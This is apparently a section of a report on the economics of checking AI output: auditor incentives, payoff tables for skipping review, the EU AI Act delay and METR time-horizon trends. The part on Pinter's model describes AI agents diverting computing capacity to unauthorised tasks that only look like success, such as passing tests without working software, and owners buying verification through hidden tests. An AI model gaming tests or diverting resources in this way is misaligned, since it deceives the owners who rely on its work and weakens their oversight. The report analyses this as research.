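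Verifiers would also compete for customers, who may prefer a lenient one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, measured this problem among environmental auditors. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. A law on AI verifiers could copy all three changes, but repeat checks would cost more and be less conclusive because the quality of legal advice is harder to measure than pollution.

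Verifiers also hire from the same pool of experts as everyone else. A doctor who leaves a hospital to audit AI for a verifier does not increase the number of doctors. Review capacity grows only if the verifier has better tools or if one test serves many customers.

California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems. In its original form, it also gave developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits over injuries. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but a victim could have lost compensation because a verifier had missed a fault. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. In September 2025, California instead enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety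 frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to hire a verifier.

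## Competition to deploy and the cost of slowing down

Independent auditors, planted errors and trials of reviewers all take money and time. A company that pays for them may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that requires them may fear falling behind. Whether competition prevents careful checking depends mainly on who bears the harm from errors and whether anyone can see who has checked.

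### Why two firms might both skip review

Suppose two firms sell AI-drafted contracts to the same customers. Together they earn €100 million a year, which they share equally if they behave alike. Proper review costs each firm €10 million. A firm that skips it delivers sooner and takes €10 million of income from a rival that still reviews. Its errors also cost €16 million in refunds and lost sales, but the rival bears half of that because customers lose trust in AI-drafted contracts generally.

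| Yearly profit in € million | Firm B reviews | Firm B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A reviews | A: 40, B: 40 | A: 22, B: 52 |
| Firm A skips review | A: 52, B: 22 | A: 34, B: 34 |

Whatever B does, A earns €12 million more by skipping review. A saves €10 million on review, gains €10 million in business from B, and bears €8 million of the damage. If B also skips, the second €10 million is a loss A avoids rather than a gain. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn €34 million each, although each would earn €40 million if both reviewed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the losses of customers who sign faulty contracts.

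The firms compete every year, which gives them some reason to keep reviewing. If A stops reviewing and B does the same a year later, A gains €12 million in the first year and loses €6 million in every year after that. From the fourth year on, A is worse off overall than if it had kept reviewing. But review happens inside the firm, so B may not notice right away that A has stopped. If B takes three years to notice, A gains €36 million before it loses anything.

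### When a rule for both firms works

A law that made both firms review would raise their profits from €34 million to €40 million each, so they might welcome it. For the law to work, the expected penalty for skipping review must exceed the €12 million a firm gains by skipping it. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed €120 million, three times what a careful firm earns in a year. If the maximum fine is €15 million, inspectors have to catch more than 80% of violations.

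The law also fails if it binds only one competitor. If B operates abroad and can ignore it, A earns €22 million by obeying, compared with €34 million without the law. A will then probably lobby against it or move. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by covering everyone who sells in their market, as the EU's AI Act does. That protects A at home, but not when both firms compete for customers in a third country.

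AI use that nobody can detect is harder to deal with. If the law requires review only of AI-drafted contracts, a firm can claim that a lawyer wrote them, and an inspector can rarely prove otherwise from the text alone. Requiring review of all contracts removes the reason to lie about AI, though an inspector still has to find out whether anyone reviewed them.

### The race between countries

No government can impose a rule on two rival countries. Catalini and colleagues describe their competition in AI with a formula:

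security = own capability − rivalry × the other country's capability

Suppose each of two countries has a capability of 10, or 8 if it slows down to make its AI safer, and rivalry is 1. If neither slows down, each has a security of 0. If only one slows down, its security falls to −2. The paper concludes that each country will put as little into alignment as it can, and that competition pushes both to deploy agents faster than they can align them. It applies the same reasoning to AI laboratories.

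The formula does not quite produce a prisoner's dilemma, because it contains no term for accidents. Each country has a security of 0 whether both race or both slow down, so neither loses anything when both race. With a rivalry of 0.5, racing together gives a better result than slowing down together, 5 instead of 4. The paper describes the missing risk in words, saying that defeat by a rival seems immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. If each country that races also causes accidents that lower both countries' results by 1 unit, a rivalry of 0.5 does produce a dilemma, because racing together now yields 3 and slowing down together 4, but a country that races alone gets 5.

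The conclusion also assumes that making AI safer slows capability progress. This is plausible for a long pause before release, but less so for checking the AI's output. An army that cannot tell when its AI is wrong gains less from it than test scores suggest, so rivalry could also lead governments to invest in better checks. If safety measures do slow a country down, an agreement would help only if each side could confirm that the other was keeping it.

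### When careful checking pays

Buyers can reverse the result in the payoff table. If the careful firm takes more than €2 million of income from the careless one, instead of losing €10 million to it, reviewing becomes the better choice for both firms. A hospital or a bank might well pay that much more for contracts it can rely on.

Reviewing AI work gives a firm a competitive advantage only if buyers can tell which firms do it. Suppose a reviewed report is worth €100 to a buyer and an unreviewed one €60, and review costs the seller €30. Buyers who can tell them apart pay €100 for the reviewed report and €60 for the other, which leaves the careful seller with €70 and the careless one with €60, before other costs. Buyers who cannot tell, and who think half the reports are reviewed, pay €80 for either. The careful seller then keeps €50 and the careless one €80. Careful sellers give up, and the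 price falls to €60. Catalini and colleagues warn of such a "lemons market" for the work of AI agents. They also expect buyers to pay a premium for credible records of how work was produced, which would let careful sellers show that their reports were reviewed.

Firms also check more when errors hurt them directly. An online shop loses sales during an outage, which may be why Amazon slowed some changes to critical systems, whatever role AI played in its outages. In the payoff table, however, even a firm that bore the full €16 million of damage would gain €4 million by skipping checks, because it would still take customers from its rival. Skipping would lose the firm money only if it bore more than €20 million, for example because customers could sue for their own losses.

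There is little direct evidence on how often firms skip review because of competition. In a 2025 survey across 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Pressure from competitors may explain some of this, but so may laziness or misplaced trust.

OpenAI has been more explicit about competitors. It wrote in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. The statement concerns safeguards for whole models, not the review of individual outputs, but its reasoning is consistent with the payoff table.

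In public software projects, by contrast, the share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell by about three quarters in under a year, as described earlier, while agents were becoming more common. Maintainers of these projects have to deal with the faults they let in, and anyone can look up whether a change had a reviewer. Both conditions favour checking, but at many companies outsiders can't see whether a change was reviewed.

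### Can owners buy too much verification?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that companies will not necessarily check too little, although economists usually expect them to because others share the benefits. In the model, an AI agent divides a company's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task whose result only looks like success, such as passing a test without delivering the software the owner wanted. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

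Market prices restrain agents that neglect useful work to some extent. When agents across the economy do this, companies want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have more reason to do it.

The owner can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that deny the agent credit for code that only seems to work. Each owner who does this expects to hire more engineers at the current wage and earn more. But if all owners do it, they compete for the same engineers and wages rise. Useful work then earns each owner less than expected, and agents partly return to the unauthorised task. So if companies share no risk, owners buy too much verification, and people would be slightly better off if all owners cut it a little.

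This can change when diverted capacity also endangers other companies, for instance through an attack that spreads across shared systems. One owner's verification then protects everyone, but nobody pays the owner for that. This benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect, so Pinter cannot say in general whether owners verify too little. But people are better off if owners move a little money from AI capacity to verification, even in cases where extra verification alone would not have helped them. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays about the same at first, while agents divert less and a common loss becomes less likely.

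A common risk can also feed on itself. If agents expect a disaster to wipe out most profits, their score on the unauthorised task becomes more attractive by comparison, they divert more, and disaster becomes more likely. In one illustration, the chance of a common loss is:

chance of a common loss = 1 − e^(−5 × share of capacity diverted)

Under the same conditions, agents could settle into diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity. The chance of a common loss would be about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second.

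Pinter chose those numbers to show that both outcomes are possible. The paper also uses 12 assessments from four AI models to get more realistic numbers. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, with no second, worse outcome. These assessments are guesses. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply that the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%.

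The model weakens the argument that companies must be checking too little simply because others benefit when they check. But it does not show that hospitals or law firms check AI output too much. Verification in the model discourages agents from pursuing the wrong goal, and an honest mistake does not count as diversion. The model also does not include patients or clients who suffer from a single error, and the case for mandatory review is strongest where such harm is possible.

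### What mandatory review costs

A review rule delays good systems along with bad ones. According to Waymo, its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If a rule had delayed 10 million of those miles and people had driven them instead, there would have been about 31 more injury crashes. But nobody could have known this before the cars had driven, so a regulator has to weigh the harm from a delay against what the review might reveal.

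Suppose a new hospital system has an 80% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 300 extra deaths a year, and a year of use would show which. Releasing it at once would save 20 lives on average in that year. A three-month trial that gave the answer would save 60 on average, because the hospital would use the system for the remaining nine months only if it saved lives. Any such trial shorter than nine months would save more lives on average than immediate release. Delay is therefore easier to justify when it produces information than when systems are waiting for a reviewer to become available.

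Compliance costs that are fixed per system are harder for small firms to recover, because they have fewer customers to spread them across. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the European Commission estimates the additional compliance cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. At the higher figure, a start-up with 20 customers has to recover €2,020 from each, while a company with 20,000 customers has to recover about €2. A five-minute check of each output costs a small firm about as much per output as a large one. Rules that require documents and trials therefore favour large companies more than rules that require people to check outputs.

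The EU has responded by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger "small mid-caps", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. This makes it easier for them to compete, but a misdiagnosis by a start-up's software harms a patient as much as one by a large company's. The shared trials described earlier would save money without lowering the standard.

When an AI system outperforms its reviewers, a company may be paying for review that makes its work less accurate. It would have to keep paying for that review as long as the law required a person to approve each output.

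### Why the EU postponed its rules

According to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, the Commission gave two main reasons for proposing to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems: member states had been slow to implement the Act, and companies needed time to adapt. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* also cites the missing standards and guidance, and the wider package's aim of making Europe more competitive.

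Armangau quotes Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge. He was objecting to the whole package, including proposed changes to data protection law.

Others thought the changes did too little for business. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" action. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has only postponed them.

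The EU had real practical reasons for the delay. Many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, and Hanane Taidi, who represents companies that assess compliance, told Armangau that the system could not fully function without those authorities. In the payoff example, a rule without inspectors would leave both firms at €34 million, or leave whichever one obeyed voluntarily worse off. But the critics are also right that the delay has drawbacks. Until the rules take effect, people applying for jobs or loans lack the protection the EU promised them, and a company that has already paid for compliance gains no legal advantage over one that waited.

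The Commission originally wanted the rules to start earlier if the standards and guidance were ready, and on the later dates if they were not. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, to make the rules more predictable. Fixed dates also give companies no extra time if the standards bodies, in which many of them take part, are slow. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can make the same case for another delay.

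### How far AI could advance during the delay

METR measures progress by how long a task takes human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone systems, the horizon would grow about 22-fold:

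2^(16 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 22

The best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours, so they would reach about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026), which would give only a fivefold increase over 16 months. As of an update that month, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% either way gives an increase of between 16-fold and 31-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3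 times too long or too short.

AI's progress on work inside companies may be slower than these tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and their results are harder to check automatically.

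A rule that requires a person to approve each output nevertheless becomes harder to follow as tasks get longer. If checking takes a fifth as long as the work would have taken a person, a 27-hour task needs about five hours of review and a 590-hour task about three working weeks. Companies would have a strong reason to shorten the review or evade the rule. This trend affects the systems the EU had in mind less. Ranking one job application, for example, is a short task that will take about as long to check in 2027 as it does today, unless employers hand the whole recruitment process to an agent.
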